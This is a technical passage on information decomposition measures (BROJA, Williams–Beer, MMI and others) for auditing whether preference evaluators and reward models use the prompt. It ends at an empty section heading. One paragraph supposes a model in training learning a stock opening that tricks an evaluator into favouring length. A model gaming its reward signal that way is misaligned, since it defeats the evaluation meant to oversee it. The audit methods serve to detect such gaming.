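The split of a preference label can change even when the evaluator stays the same. The half-obedient evaluator picks the longer response under "be long" and picks at random under "be short". So far, the two responses in a pair have differed only in length. Now suppose that both open with "Here is a full account" whenever the prompt says "be long", and with "In brief" whenever it says "be short". One response is still longer than the other, and the evaluator ignores the openings. But anyone who sees the responses can now infer the instruction, and so can predict the label as well as someone who also sees the prompt. The response-unique information rises from 0.189 to 0.5 bits, and synergy falls from 0.311 bits to zero.

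An evaluator that never reads the prompt could produce the same data. It would pick the longer response after "Here is a full account" and pick at random after "In brief". Each combination of prompt, responses and label has the same probability for both evaluators, so no formula based on these probabilities, including a better redundancy measure, can tell them apart. Liardi and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can give the same probability distribution, and that a purely statistical method cannot distinguish them.

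### Why ordinary preference data show no synergy

The uncertainty about the prompt that remains once the responses are known sets a limit on synergy:

S = I(P;L|Q) = H(P|Q) − H(P|Q,L) ≤ H(P|Q).

If each pair of responses occurs under only one prompt, H(P|Q) is zero, so the synergy is zero for any evaluator. Ordinary preference datasets hardly ever repeat a pair of responses under another prompt. In such data, a perfect evaluator and one that never reads the prompt both have zero synergy, and collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't change that.

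A partial clue removes part of the synergy. Suppose the opening words match the instruction only 90% of the time. An evaluator that always obeys the instruction would have 1 bit of synergy without the clue, but with it has 0.469 bits of synergy and 0.531 bits unique to the responses. This is the most synergy possible here, because the opening words leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the instruction.

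Recording less about the responses does not solve the problem, because a summary of the responses can create synergy that has nothing to do with reading the prompt. If the auditor records only which response is longer, the opening words drop out of the data. The half-obedient evaluator again shows 0.311 bits of synergy, but so does the evaluator that never reads the prompt. That evaluator's label depends on the opening words, and the instruction now acts as a proxy for them.

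### Judging the same responses under many prompts

The remedy is to change how the auditor collects the data. In a *crossed design*, the auditor chooses prompts independently of the responses, so the evaluator judges the same pair under many prompts. Some pairs that open with "In brief" then appear under "be long". The two evaluators now give different results, in bits:

| Evaluator | Observed pairing: unique to responses | Observed pairing: synergy | Crossed design: unique to responses | Crossed design: synergy |
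|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the instruction in the prompt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| Infers the instruction from the opening words | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Let f(p,q) be the probability that the evaluator chooses the first response when the prompt is p and the pair, in the order shown, is q. Let h(w) be the entropy of a label that is "first" with probability w. In a crossed design, the synergy is the average over all pairs of

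h(average of f(p,q) over prompts) − average over prompts of h(f(p,q)).

The first term is the uncertainty about the evaluator's choice for someone who knows the pair but not the prompt, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the prompt. The difference is zero only if the evaluator chooses the first response with the same probability under every prompt. Synergy in a crossed design therefore measures how much the choice between two fixed responses changes with the prompt. If a deterministic evaluator reverses its verdict on a pair under half of the prompts, that pair contributes 1 bit. The pair contributes 0.469 bits if the verdict reverses under one prompt in ten, and 0.081 bits if it reverses under one in a hundred.

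The measure does not reflect the direction of the change. An evaluator that always does the opposite of what the prompt asks also has 1 bit of synergy, so the auditor still has to check whether the choices are right.

Not every response has to appear with every prompt. If each pair of responses appears equally often under its own prompt and one different prompt, H(P|Q) is at least 1 bit, which is enough because a label with two values can never have more than 1 bit of synergy. The prompt and the responses are not fully independent here, but random order still keeps the redundancy at zero.

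### Partial-input baselines in language inference

Researchers met a similar problem in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to choose the label. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the test examples in the SNLI dataset, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it reached 52% to 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

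The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one sentence for each label. To contradict the premise, they often used words such as "nobody" and "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose, and tended to be longer. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs behind the premises showed dogs. Poliak and colleagues independently found similar clues in several datasets in the same year.

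A classifier like this is called a *partial-input baseline*. The equivalent for an evaluator predicts the preference label from the two responses alone, and its success reflects I(Q;L). Gururangan and colleagues also tested models that read both sentences. One was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, but only 72.7% of the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

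That conclusion went too far. Examples with an obvious clue may also be easier for a model that reads the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited premises to create examples on which a hypothesis-only model must fail. Models trained on both the premise and the hypothesis still solved most of them. The paper describes partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score shows that a model could be ignoring the premise, but not that it is. Likewise, high response-unique information under the observed pairing shows only that an evaluator could be ignoring the prompt.

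A low score is no guarantee either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Each label corresponded to three combinations of code words, and neither word alone carried any information about the label. With the nine combinations equally common, this is a three-valued exclusive-or, with 1.585 bits of synergy. A model can get every label right by looking up the combination, without understanding either sentence.

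Feng and colleagues found a milder form of this in the real data. A hypothesis-only model labelled 70.1% of SNLI examples correctly. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the model had previously missed, though that noun would usually be useless to a person. An evaluator could likewise get synergy from a crude rule, such as preferring whichever response repeats the last noun of the prompt. Synergy in a crossed design proves that the prompt affects the choice, but not that the evaluator uses the prompt well.

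*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on examples written by language models, so such clues do not depend on crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples did much better on other models' examples than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways. This matters for preference data because language models usually write the responses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds clues in SNLI's human-written hypotheses. A simple classifier used the words of a hypothesis to predict whether a hypothesis-only model would be confident about its label, and was right more than 78% of the time.

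*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) tries to reduce the bias by training a model to make the premise probable given the hypothesis and the label. The method assumes that premise and hypothesis are independent when the label is unknown, which is doubtful for SNLI because people wrote each hypothesis with the premise in front of them. An auditor can avoid this assumption by crossing prompts with responses or pairing them at random, which makes the two independent.

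### Observation or intervention

Researchers also disagree about whether to break up naturally occurring combinations of inputs when calculating Shapley values, which divide a model's output in a particular case among its inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change it makes. This requires a rule for what the model's output would be when only some of the inputs are known. The *observational* rule averages the output over values of the missing inputs that tend to occur with the known ones. The *interventional* rule averages it over values drawn from the missing inputs' overall distribution, even if the resulting combinations never occur in practice.

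Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional rule with an example. A model copies its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always the same fair bit. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. The observational rule credits each input with ¼, even though the second has no effect on the output. The interventional rule credits the first input with the whole ½.

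In this example, the observational analysis attributes influence to an input that the model ignores. In the toy audit, it made the opposite error and found no synergy for an evaluator that used the prompt. Both errors arise because one input predicts the other.

Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however those inputs are related in the outside world, so finding the effect of one input means changing it and leaving the others alone. They tested this on linear models, where each input's true contribution is known, using simulated data and motion data from smartphones. The values computed by this interventional method came closer to the true contributions.

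Other authors accept this only for some purposes. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the interventional approach, which it calls marginal, for explaining a model. It finds the observational approach better suited to explaining the wider system that supplies the model's inputs, because impossible combinations of inputs could cause trouble there. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third approach, which also credits an input for its indirect effects. A prompt has such effects, since a language model would have written different responses to a different prompt.

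Intervention is better suited to an audit, which examines the evaluator rather than the process that produced the responses. However, the objection about impossible combinations still matters. If an auditor pairs a question about French history with two answers about databases, the evaluator has to make a choice that it may never face in use and probably never faced in training. That choice may reveal little about how it compares two reasonable answers.

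Responses that reliably reveal the prompt may stop doing so, which weakens one possible defence of the observed pairing, that inferring the prompt does no harm. For example, a language model in training could learn to open with "Here is a full account" whatever the prompt asks for, because that opening leads the evaluator to favour length. An evaluator that reads the prompt would detect the mismatch, but one that infers the instruction from the response would not. This difference doesn't show up in the observed pairing until the responses change.

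### Choosing the replacement prompts

Deleting the prompt is a poor substitute for changing it. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) explain in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on two inputs has not learned what to do with one, so its output may reflect the unfamiliar format rather than how much it usually relies on the missing text.

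The researchers replace one input with the same part of a randomly chosen example. In language inference, a random premise almost always has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the right label becomes neutral. They take the cases where a model originally answered entailment or contradiction, try five random replacements for each, and count how often the answer changes. To check that the answer should change, they inspected 50 mismatched examples from each of ten datasets. It should have changed in every example from six datasets, and in 92% to 98% of the examples from the other four.

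The test gave different results from a partial-input baseline. Models did not always rely on a clue in the data. GPT-3 relied less on the replaced input when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy improved, so an audit that measured only accuracy would have missed the change.

Preferences are harder to test in this way because they have no neutral label. If neither response answers the new prompt, the evaluator still has to choose one, and there may be no right choice, so an unchanged verdict is weak evidence that the evaluator ignores the prompt. The table compares three ways of replacing the prompt "Name the capital of France in one word" when the two answers are the single word "Paris" and a three-page history of the city.

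| Replacement | Example | If the evaluator still prefers "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | "How do I reverse a list in Python?" | Neither response helps, so it may be falling back on a general preference |
| Topically similar | "Which French city should I visit?" | Both responses are relevant, and "Paris" may still be the better answer |
| Minimally edited | "Describe the capital of France in three pages" | It has ignored the request or given it too little weight |

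Random replacement takes little work and needs no judgement about which prompts are similar, but it can hide an evaluator's use of the prompt. Suppose an evaluator chooses correctly under the prompt that a pair was written for, and chooses the longer response under any unrelated prompt. If the shorter response is correct, only the original prompt makes the evaluator choose it. With 100 equally common prompts, that pair contributes 0.081 bits of synergy. If the original prompt appears half of the time and the other 99 share the rest, the pair contributes 1 bit. The evaluator is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to report how often each pair appeared with its original prompt.

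Replacing prompts at random can also overstate the synergy that matters in practice. An evaluator might give erratic verdicts when the prompt doesn't match the responses, but always choose the longer response when both are on topic. Those erratic verdicts would count as synergy even though the evaluator ignores differences between ordinary prompts.

Topically similar prompts produce fewer absurd combinations. But similar prompts often call for the same choice, and then even a perfect evaluator has little synergy. The auditor needs to know which response should win under each prompt, and may need people to judge that.

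Minimal edits give the clearest evidence because a small change to the prompt reverses the correct choice while both responses stay on topic. Mao and colleagues made edits of this kind when they added length requests to copied prompts. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the numbers in a question generally moved the scores of reward models for mathematics more than swapping in another question.

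Minimal edits test only what the auditor thinks to change. An evaluator may adjust its preferences to every request about length and still fail to penalize a response that answers the wrong question. Writing edits by hand is also slow, as Elazar and colleagues observe of earlier studies. A reasonable audit would use minimal edits covering length, language, topic and factual detail, and add random replacements as a separate test. It should report the synergy for each kind of edit separately, because a pooled figure would depend on how many of each kind the auditor included.

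### Partial effective information decomposition

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, make intervention part of the decomposition itself. Their method sets the inputs to every possible combination equally often and records what the system does. The mutual information between inputs and output in these artificial data is called *effective information*, or EI. The unique information of each input is its own effective information, and synergy is whatever remains:

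S = EI(X,Y→T) − EI(X→T) − EI(Y→T).

When the inputs are set this way, the result does not depend on how often each combination occurs in ordinary data. For example, the obedient evaluator keeps its full bit of synergy even if most ordinary prompts contain "be long". Yang and colleagues also prove that synergy cannot be negative for discrete variables, because it equals the dependence between the inputs once the output is known, which is never below zero.

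The formula has no redundancy term because the method makes the inputs independent. For the logical AND of two bits, this sets redundancy to its lower limit, and several established measures disagree with the resulting split. Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that zero redundancy follows from general requirements for PID. Their proof uses a *target chain rule*, under which the redundancy about two facts equals the redundancy about one plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.

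Liardi and colleagues prove that this rule conflicts with self-redundancy, symmetry and monotonicity. In their counterexample, the sources are two independent fair bits, and the target consists of the first bit and the exclusive-or of both. If we begin with the exclusive-or, neither source alone reveals anything about it, so the redundancy is zero. Once the exclusive-or is known, each source determines the other, so both reveal the first bit, which adds 1 bit of redundancy. If we begin with the first bit, the second source reveals nothing about it. Once the first bit is known, the first source reveals nothing more about the exclusive-or. The total redundancy is therefore 1 bit in the first order and zero in the second.

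This argument uses the equality condition in monotonicity, which Yang and colleagues do not include in their list. But they assume that when the target is a copy of both sources, redundancy equals the mutual information between the sources. This assumption also gives 1 bit of redundancy in the step where each source determines the other, provided that relabelling the target does not change the redundancy. Zero redundancy between independent inputs is therefore better understood as a choice of definition than as a consequence of the requirements.

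The choice makes no difference for a shuffled preference label without position bias, because the prompt alone has no information about the label. The formula then reduces to I(P;L|Q), which is the synergy of a crossed design where every prompt and every pair is equally common. For a score, the method gives the synergy at the lower limit on redundancy, which is the cautious figure to use as evidence that a reward model checks whether responses fit their prompts. Lyu and colleagues instead build an intervention into the definition of unique information.

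Almost all possible strings of characters are gibberish, so it makes little sense to test an evaluator on all of them equally often, as one could with two-valued inputs. The auditor has to choose a list of prompts and responses, and the result depends on that list. Adding ten near-copies of one prompt, for instance, gives that prompt more weight. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that constraints on the variables in real systems often make some combinations unrealistic. They also cannot guarantee non-negative synergy for continuous variables.

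In their main application, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast ozone 12 hours ahead at monitoring stations in Hangzhou, then varied its inputs to see which stations and pollutants affected the forecasts. The network used two pollutants and eight weather variables but no data on emissions, which influence both pollutants. They therefore warn that the results describe the trained network and are not direct evidence about the atmosphere. This is less of a limitation for an audit, because its subject is the trained evaluator.

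## Definitions based on how useful each input is

An auditor whose target T is a score rather than a preference label has to choose a redundancy measure. Many proposed measures compare how useful the prompt X and the response Y would each be on their own for predicting the score.

### Minimum specific information

Mutual information is an average over outcomes, so two sources can carry equal amounts of it and still be informative about different scores. Williams and Beer therefore compare the sources one score at a time. The *specific information* that the prompt carries about a particular score t is

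I(T=t;X) = Σ p(x|t) [log₂ 1/p(t) − log₂ 1/p(t|x)],

where the sum runs over prompts. The term log₂ 1/p(t) is the surprise of seeing the score t, and specific information is the average amount by which knowing the prompt reduces it. For each score, Williams and Beer take whichever source has less specific information, and then average over scores:

R = Σ p(t) min{I(T=t;X), I(T=t;Y)}.

To adapt one of Williams and Beer's examples to an evaluator, suppose a reward model gives 2 points if the prompt is in French, 1 point if the response contains code, and otherwise 0. The three scores are equally common, and French prompts never receive code. The prompt carries 1.585 bits about a score of 2, because a French prompt guarantees that score, but only 0.585 bits about a score of 0 or 1. The response carries 1.585 bits about a score of 1 and 0.585 bits about the others. For every score, the smaller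 of the two amounts is 0.585 bits, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. Each source also has 0.333 bits of unique information, and synergy is 0.333 bits. Williams and Beer interpret the redundancy as the information gained by narrowing three possible scores to two, which either source allows. The prompt alone can confirm a score of 2 and the response alone can confirm a score of 1, but confirming a score of 0 takes both.

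The same calculation shows why the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy for the two-bit copy, the reward model that adds 2 points for a science prompt and 1 point for a tidy layout. Each of the four scores has a probability of 1/4, so a score of 3 has a surprise of 2 bits. Learning that the prompt is about science raises the probability of that score to 1/2 and lowers its surprise to 1 bit, and so does learning that the layout is tidy. The other three scores work the same way, so the average reduction is 1 bit.

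### The identity requirement

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, explain what went wrong. The minimum compares only how much each source changes the probabilities of the scores, and the two sources change them by the same amount but in different directions. A science prompt leaves 2 and 3 as the possible scores, while a tidy layout leaves 1 and 3.

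They propose an additional requirement, *identity*. If the target is a copy of both sources, redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources:

Red(X,Y;(X,Y)) = I(X;Y).

Redundancy is then zero when topic and layout are independent. It would be 0.278 bits if science prompts received tidy responses 80% of the time and other prompts received untidy ones 80% of the time.

Their own measure satisfies this requirement. Each prompt x gives a distribution over scores, p(t|x). The measure replaces it with the closest distribution that can be made by mixing the distributions p(t|y) for different responses. With p*(t|x) for this replacement, the *projected information* of the prompt onto the response is

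Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p*(t|x) / p(t)].

Redundancy is the smaller of the projected information and its value with the sources exchanged. For the two-bit copy, the best imitation of "2 or 3" is an equal mixture of "1 or 3" and "0 or 2". This mixture makes all four scores equally likely, as they were before anyone saw the prompt, so the projected information is zero.

Independent sources can still have redundancy under this measure. Harder and colleagues find 0.311 bits of redundancy for the earlier reward model that gives a high score only to requested code. They call this *mechanistic redundancy* because it comes from how the target combines the sources. They distinguish it from *source redundancy*, which comes from a correlation between the sources.

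In an example closer to an ordinary score, the target is the number on one die plus α times the number on another, with faces numbered from 0 to 5. When α is 6, each total can come from only one pair of numbers, and the redundancy is zero if the dice are independent. When α is 1, many pairs give the same total, and the redundancy is positive. An additive score can therefore have redundancy when the total does not show how many points came from the prompt and how many from the response.

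Identity remains controversial, partly because researchers disagree about whether the target in a two-bit copy has separate parts. With three or more sources, it is also incompatible with guaranteeing that every atom is non-negative. Liardi and colleagues trace many of the known conflicts to one example, in which X and Y are independent fair bits, Z is their exclusive-or, and the target consists of all three. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target holds 2 bits of information. Identity makes the redundancy between any two of the sources zero. But the one bit that X supplies is also available from Y and Z together, so the atom {X}{YZ} must be 1 bit, and so must {Y}{XZ} and {Z}{XY}. These three atoms add up to 3 bits, which is more than the target holds, so some other atom must be negative. An audit with only two sources avoids this problem.

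### Unique information as an advantage in a bet

*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) starts from how unique information helps with decisions in which the reward depends on the chosen action and the score. The prompt has unique information if, in at least one such decision, someone who sees only the prompt can expect a higher reward than someone who sees only the response. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as a game in which Alice must prove that her variable contains information the other lacks. In the two-bit copy, both sources have unique information. Someone who knows the topic always wins a bet on whether the score is at least 2, and someone who knows the layout always wins a bet on whether it is odd.

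Each person sees only one source, so the outcome of such bets depends on how the prompt relates to the score and how the response relates to the score, but not on which prompts go with which responses. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that unique information should depend only on the two source-target marginals, p(x,t) and p(y,t). Redundancy is I(X;T) minus the prompt's unique information, so it must also depend only on these marginals. Only synergy may depend on how prompts and responses are combined.

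Their measure, known as BROJA from the authors' initials, follows from this in two steps. Consider every joint distribution q of prompt, response and score that has the same two marginals as the data. Redundancy and both kinds of unique information are the same for all of these distributions, so any difference in the total information must be a difference in synergy. BROJA sets synergy to zero where the total is lowest. If that lowest total is

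I* = min over q of I_q(X,Y;T),

the four atoms for the real data are

U_X = I* − I(Y;T)

U_Y = I* − I(X;T)

R = I(X;T) + I(Y;T) − I*

S = I(X,Y;T) − I*.

The minimization is convex, which makes it suitable for numerical methods, and simple cases can be solved by hand. The table shows the reward model that checks for code. The last column keeps both marginals but pairs the low-scoring prompts and responses differently.

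| Prompt asks for code | Response contains code | Score | Probability in the data | Probability after rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Low | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | Low | 1/4 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Low | 1/4 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Low | 0 | 1/4 |
| Yes | Yes | High | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After the rearrangement, the prompt asks for code exactly when the response contains it. The second source then adds nothing to the first, so the total falls from 0.811 bits to the 0.311 bits that one source carries. It cannot fall any lower, so I* is 0.311 bits, which gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information. In the two-bit copy, the score determines both topic and layout, so no rearrangement is possible. I* is therefore the full 2 bits, which gives each source 1 bit of unique information and leaves no redundancy or synergy.

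Griffith and Koch independently arrived at the same quantity, starting from *union information*, the information that at least one source supplies alone. I* is their union information, and Kolchinsky (2019) notes in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* that the redundancy derived from it is identical to BROJA's.

Bertschinger and colleagues also prove that BROJA gives the least synergy and the most unique information of any measure that has non-negative atoms and depends only on the two marginals in the way they require. This group includes Williams and Beer's measure and Harder and colleagues' measure. BROJA is the only measure in the group under which the two marginals alone never determine whether there is synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues consider this a fault in the other measures because they think synergy should lie in how the sources combine.

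They also show that the prompt's unique information cannot increase when an auditor adds another variable to the description of the response. If it is positive when the auditor records only length, it may therefore fall to zero once layout and vocabulary are included.

### Blackwell's theorem

BROJA gives the prompt no unique information exactly when someone could imitate the prompt from the response. The imitation is a random rule λ(x|y) that produces a substitute prompt from each response, with

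p(x|t) = Σ λ(x|y) p(y|t)

for every score t, where the sum runs over responses. The substitute then has the same relationship to the score as the real prompt. Statisticians call it a *garbling* of the response, since the rule can only add noise.

A person who can produce this substitute from the response never needs the real prompt to bet on the score, because any strategy that uses the prompt will do equally well with the substitute. *Blackwell's theorem* adds the converse, that if no rule can produce such a substitute, the prompt is more useful than the response in some decision problem. This ranking of sources is called the *Blackwell order*. It is only partial, because two sources may each be better for different bets, as in the two-bit copy.

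In the code example, the prompt and the response have the same relationship to the score, so each is a perfect substitute for the other. But the reward model still uses the prompt. If the response contains code, changing the prompt from a request for code to something else changes the score from high to low. Zero unique information in the prompt means that the prompt predicts the score no better than the response does, so an auditor should not report it as evidence that the evaluator ignores the prompt.

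### The objection to rearranging the data

The request for code and the presence of code were independent in the data, but they always match in the rearranged distribution. Half of the code written in response to a request for code also gets a low score there, though the real model never scores such code low. Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that BROJA overstates redundancy by creating correlation between the sources in this way. They also report an argument that the decision problems BROJA is based on are too narrow, and that a broader class of games violates the assumption that only the two marginals matter.

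BROJA's defenders can answer that the rearrangement is a step in a calculation, not a description of the evaluator. If redundancy depends only on the two marginals and the atoms must be non-negative, no definition can give a lower redundancy than BROJA's. The dispute is therefore about whether redundancy depends only on the two marginals.

An example from Van Santen and colleagues shows how the results depend on the definition of redundancy. Suppose high and low scores are equally common, and one feature of the prompt and one feature of the response each match the score 90% of the time. Each feature then carries 0.531 bits of information about the score. If the mismatches always occur together, the two features jointly carry 0.531 bits, all of it redundant. If the mismatches are independent, they jointly carry 0.742 bits. BROJA's redundancy is still 0.531 bits, because the marginals are the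 same in both cases, and the extra 0.211 bits are synergy. If redundancy is instead set to its lower limit, each feature has 0.211 bits of unique information and there is no synergy.

Both answers are reasonable. Neither feature is better than the other for any bet, which supports BROJA. But each improves predictions for someone who already has the other, because combining them averages out independent errors, and few people would call that checking the response against the prompt. *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints* (2017) proposes an alternative that accounts for the relationship between the sources. BROJA still meets 16 of the properties in Liardi and colleagues' comparison, more than any other measure.

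### Other measures built on the Blackwell order

Kolchinsky defines redundancy directly from the Blackwell order:

R = max I(Z;T), over every Z that is a garbling of both X and Y.

This is the most information that a source could carry about the score while being no more useful than the prompt or the response in any bet. Union information reverses the definition:

I_union = min I(Z;T), over every Z of which both X and Y are garblings.

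Kolchinsky proves that this union information equals I*, so synergy is the same as under BROJA, but redundancy can differ. In the two-bit copy where layout matches topic 80% of the time, the sources have 0.278 bits of mutual information. However, all four combinations of topic and layout occur, so nothing about the score can be obtained from both sources in Kolchinsky's sense. Redundancy is therefore zero, and each source has 1 bit of unique information. These unique amounts sum to 2 bits, which exceeds the total information because the score's entropy is only 1.722 bits.

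The main objection to this approach is that the parts do not add up to the total information. *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, a 2024 paper with almost the same title as Williams and Beer's, raises this objection. Kolchinsky accepts this result. The usual sum relies on an analogy with overlapping sets, where the size of the union is the sum of the sizes minus the overlap. Kolchinsky sees no reason why information must obey the same rule, and shows that for three or more sources the rule conflicts with zero redundancy when the target is a copy of independent sources. In exchange, the definitions work for any number of sources, but an auditor who needs four atoms that sum to the total information cannot use them.

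Mages and Rohner (2023), in *Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions*, keep the sum and work through the scores one at a time, as Williams and Beer do. For each score t, someone who sees one source has to say whether the score is t. A strategy has a true-positive rate, the share of cases with score t that it identifies, and a false-positive rate, the share of other cases that it wrongly labels as t. All the pairs of rates that a source allows form a region, and a larger region means a more useful source. Combining the regions of the two sources, including all random mixtures of their strategies, gives a joint region, written X∨Y. Redundancy is

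R = Σ p(t) [I(T=t;X) + I(T=t;Y) − I(T=t;X∨Y)],

where the last term is the specific information that corresponds to the joint region.

This definition gives non-negative atoms for any number of sources, and it agrees with BROJA when the target has two values. Its weakness appears in the two-bit copy, where it gives 1 bit of redundancy, as Williams and Beer's measure did. To detect a score of 3, one person can say yes to every science prompt and another can say yes to every tidy layout. Both identify every 3 and wrongly include a third of the other cases, so their regions are identical. The same happens for the other scores. Breaking the target into yes-or-no questions loses the fact that the two people make different mistakes.

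Venkatesh and Schamberg's *deficiency* measure assumes the variables are Gaussian, meaning their joint distribution is bell-shaped. Liardi and colleagues describe it as measuring how far one source is from being at least as useful as the other in the Blackwell order. If the response can perfectly imitate the prompt, this distance is zero and the prompt has no unique information. Otherwise, it measures how much the imitation misses. The measure handles targets made up of several numbers, such as separate scores for accuracy and style, but it works only for two sources.

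### Minimum mutual information and Gaussian scores

The simplest measure in common use is *minimum mutual information*, or MMI:

R = min{I(X;T), I(Y;T)}.

MMI sets redundancy to its upper limit, so the source with less information about the score never has any unique information. Synergy is whatever that source adds once the other is known. The objection to Williams and Beer's measure applies even more strongly to MMI, which depends only on two totals and not on what the information is about. The table gives the redundancy under each measure, in bits, for three of the examples.

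| Measure | Topic and layout independent | Layout matches topic 80% of the time | Code requested and supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 | 1 | 0.311 |
| Harder and colleagues | 0 | 0.278 | 0.311 |
| BROJA | 0 | 0.278 | 0.311 |
| Kolchinsky | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Mages and Rohner | 1 | 1 | 0.311 |
| MMI | 1 | 1 | 0.311 |

They all agree about the code example because the two sources there have the same relationship to the score.

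There is a similar agreement for Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian score, even when one source carries more information than the other. A source that explains a share r² of the variance in the score carries

−½ log₂(1 − r²)

bits about it, and nothing else about its relationship to the score matters. Suppose the response explains 50% of the variance and the prompt explains 20%. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the response weakens its correlation with the score, and with the right amount of noise it explains exactly 20%. This noisy version is a perfect substitute for the prompt in any bet on the score, so by Blackwell's theorem the prompt has no unique information.

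The same substitute shows why other measures agree with MMI. If it replaced the prompt, it would add nothing for someone who knows the response, so every version of PID with non-negative atoms would set redundancy to the information in the weaker source. A measure that depends only on the two source-target marginals must then give the same redundancy for the real prompt. Van Santen and colleagues credit this result to Barrett. It explains why BROJA, Williams and Beer's measure, and Harder and colleagues' measure all equal MMI, and why researchers often use MMI for Gaussian data. Measures that also depend on the relationship between the sources may differ from MMI.

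### An additive score has synergy

Suppose an AI judge's score is the sum of a term that depends only on the prompt, a term that depends only on the response, and random variation between repeated runs. The three are independent and Gaussian, and they account for 20%, 50% and 30% of the variance. The judge never checks whether the response fits the prompt. The mutual informations are

I(X;T) = −½ log₂ 0.8 = 0.161 bits

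I(Y;T) = −½ log₂ 0.5 = 0.5 bits

I(X,Y;T) = −½ log₂ 0.3 = 0.868 bits.

| | Redundancy | Unique to prompt | Unique to response | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI and the measures equal to it | 0.161 | 0 | 0.339 | 0.368 |
| Lower limit on redundancy | 0 | 0.161 | 0.5 | 0.208 |

Under MMI, synergy is the largest atom and the prompt has no unique information. This would mislead a careless reader into concluding that the judge uses the prompt only to check the response, when it does the opposite.

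The synergy arises because the information an input provides depends on how much uncertainty is left. On its own, the prompt explains 20% of the variance, which provides 0.161 bits. Knowing the response removes half of the variance, and the prompt then explains 40% of what remains, which provides 0.368 bits. The difference, 0.208 bits, is synergy under every version of PID with non-negative atoms, so choosing a more cautious measure cannot remove it.

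The amount of synergy also depends on the noise. If the variance between runs were a tenth as large and the other two terms stayed the same, synergy under MMI would rise to 1.469 bits, and the lower limit would be 1.238 bits. The judge would be more consistent, but it still wouldn't compare the response with the prompt.

Synergy can also arise without noise or Gaussian variables. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a science prompt and 1 point for a tidy layout, instead of 2 and 1. A score of 1 no longer shows which condition was met. Each source alone provides 0.5 bits of information about the score, and the two together provide 1.5 bits, so synergy is at least 0.5 bits. Under BROJA it is 1 bit, compared with zero when a science prompt earned 2 points. Changing the points for the topic created synergy, although the model still treats prompt and response separately.

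Van Santen and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with a binary target. Each source added a fixed amount to the log-odds of one value, with no interaction between the sources. MMI still gave synergy of more than 1% of the total information in 86% of cases, and in 46% of cases it gave synergy even though the lower limit was zero.

### Comparison with analysis of variance

Analysis of variance is an older method that divides up the variance of a score instead of the information about it. In a crossed design, let m(x,y) be the average score for prompt x and response y over repeated runs. Let m(x) and m(y) be the averages for that prompt and that response, and m the overall average. The *interaction* for this combination is

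m(x,y) − m(x) − m(y) + m.

The interaction between a prompt and a response is what remains of their average score after accounting for the judge's overall average, the effect of the prompt and the effect of the response. When the score is a sum of separate terms for the prompt and the response, the interaction is zero for every combination. For the judge above, analysis of variance attributes 20% of the variance to the prompt, 50% to the response, none to the interaction and 30% to random variation. This breakdown describes how the judge works much better than the information atoms do.

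The two results are compatible because the prompt effect measures how much the average score changes when the prompt changes, while the atoms measure how well the prompt and the response predict the score, separately and together.

PID cannot distinguish additive scores from non-additive ones. If the auditor replaces every score T with e^T, each new score corresponds to exactly one old score, so all the mutual informations and atoms stay the same. But the change turns a sum of two terms into a product, so an analysis of variance now shows an interaction. Analysis of variance therefore depends on the scale of the scores, and an auditor has to justify the choice of scale. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, the original scale is a natural choice, because differences between scores on that scale determine the probability of each preference.

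On that scale, if the interaction is zero everywhere, the average gap between any two responses is the same under every prompt. If it is nonzero anywhere, some gap changes with the prompt, but the preference may never reverse. For example, the earlier model with gaps of 3 points and 1 point has an interaction but always scores the longer response higher.

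## Definitions based on single outcomes, constraints and interventions

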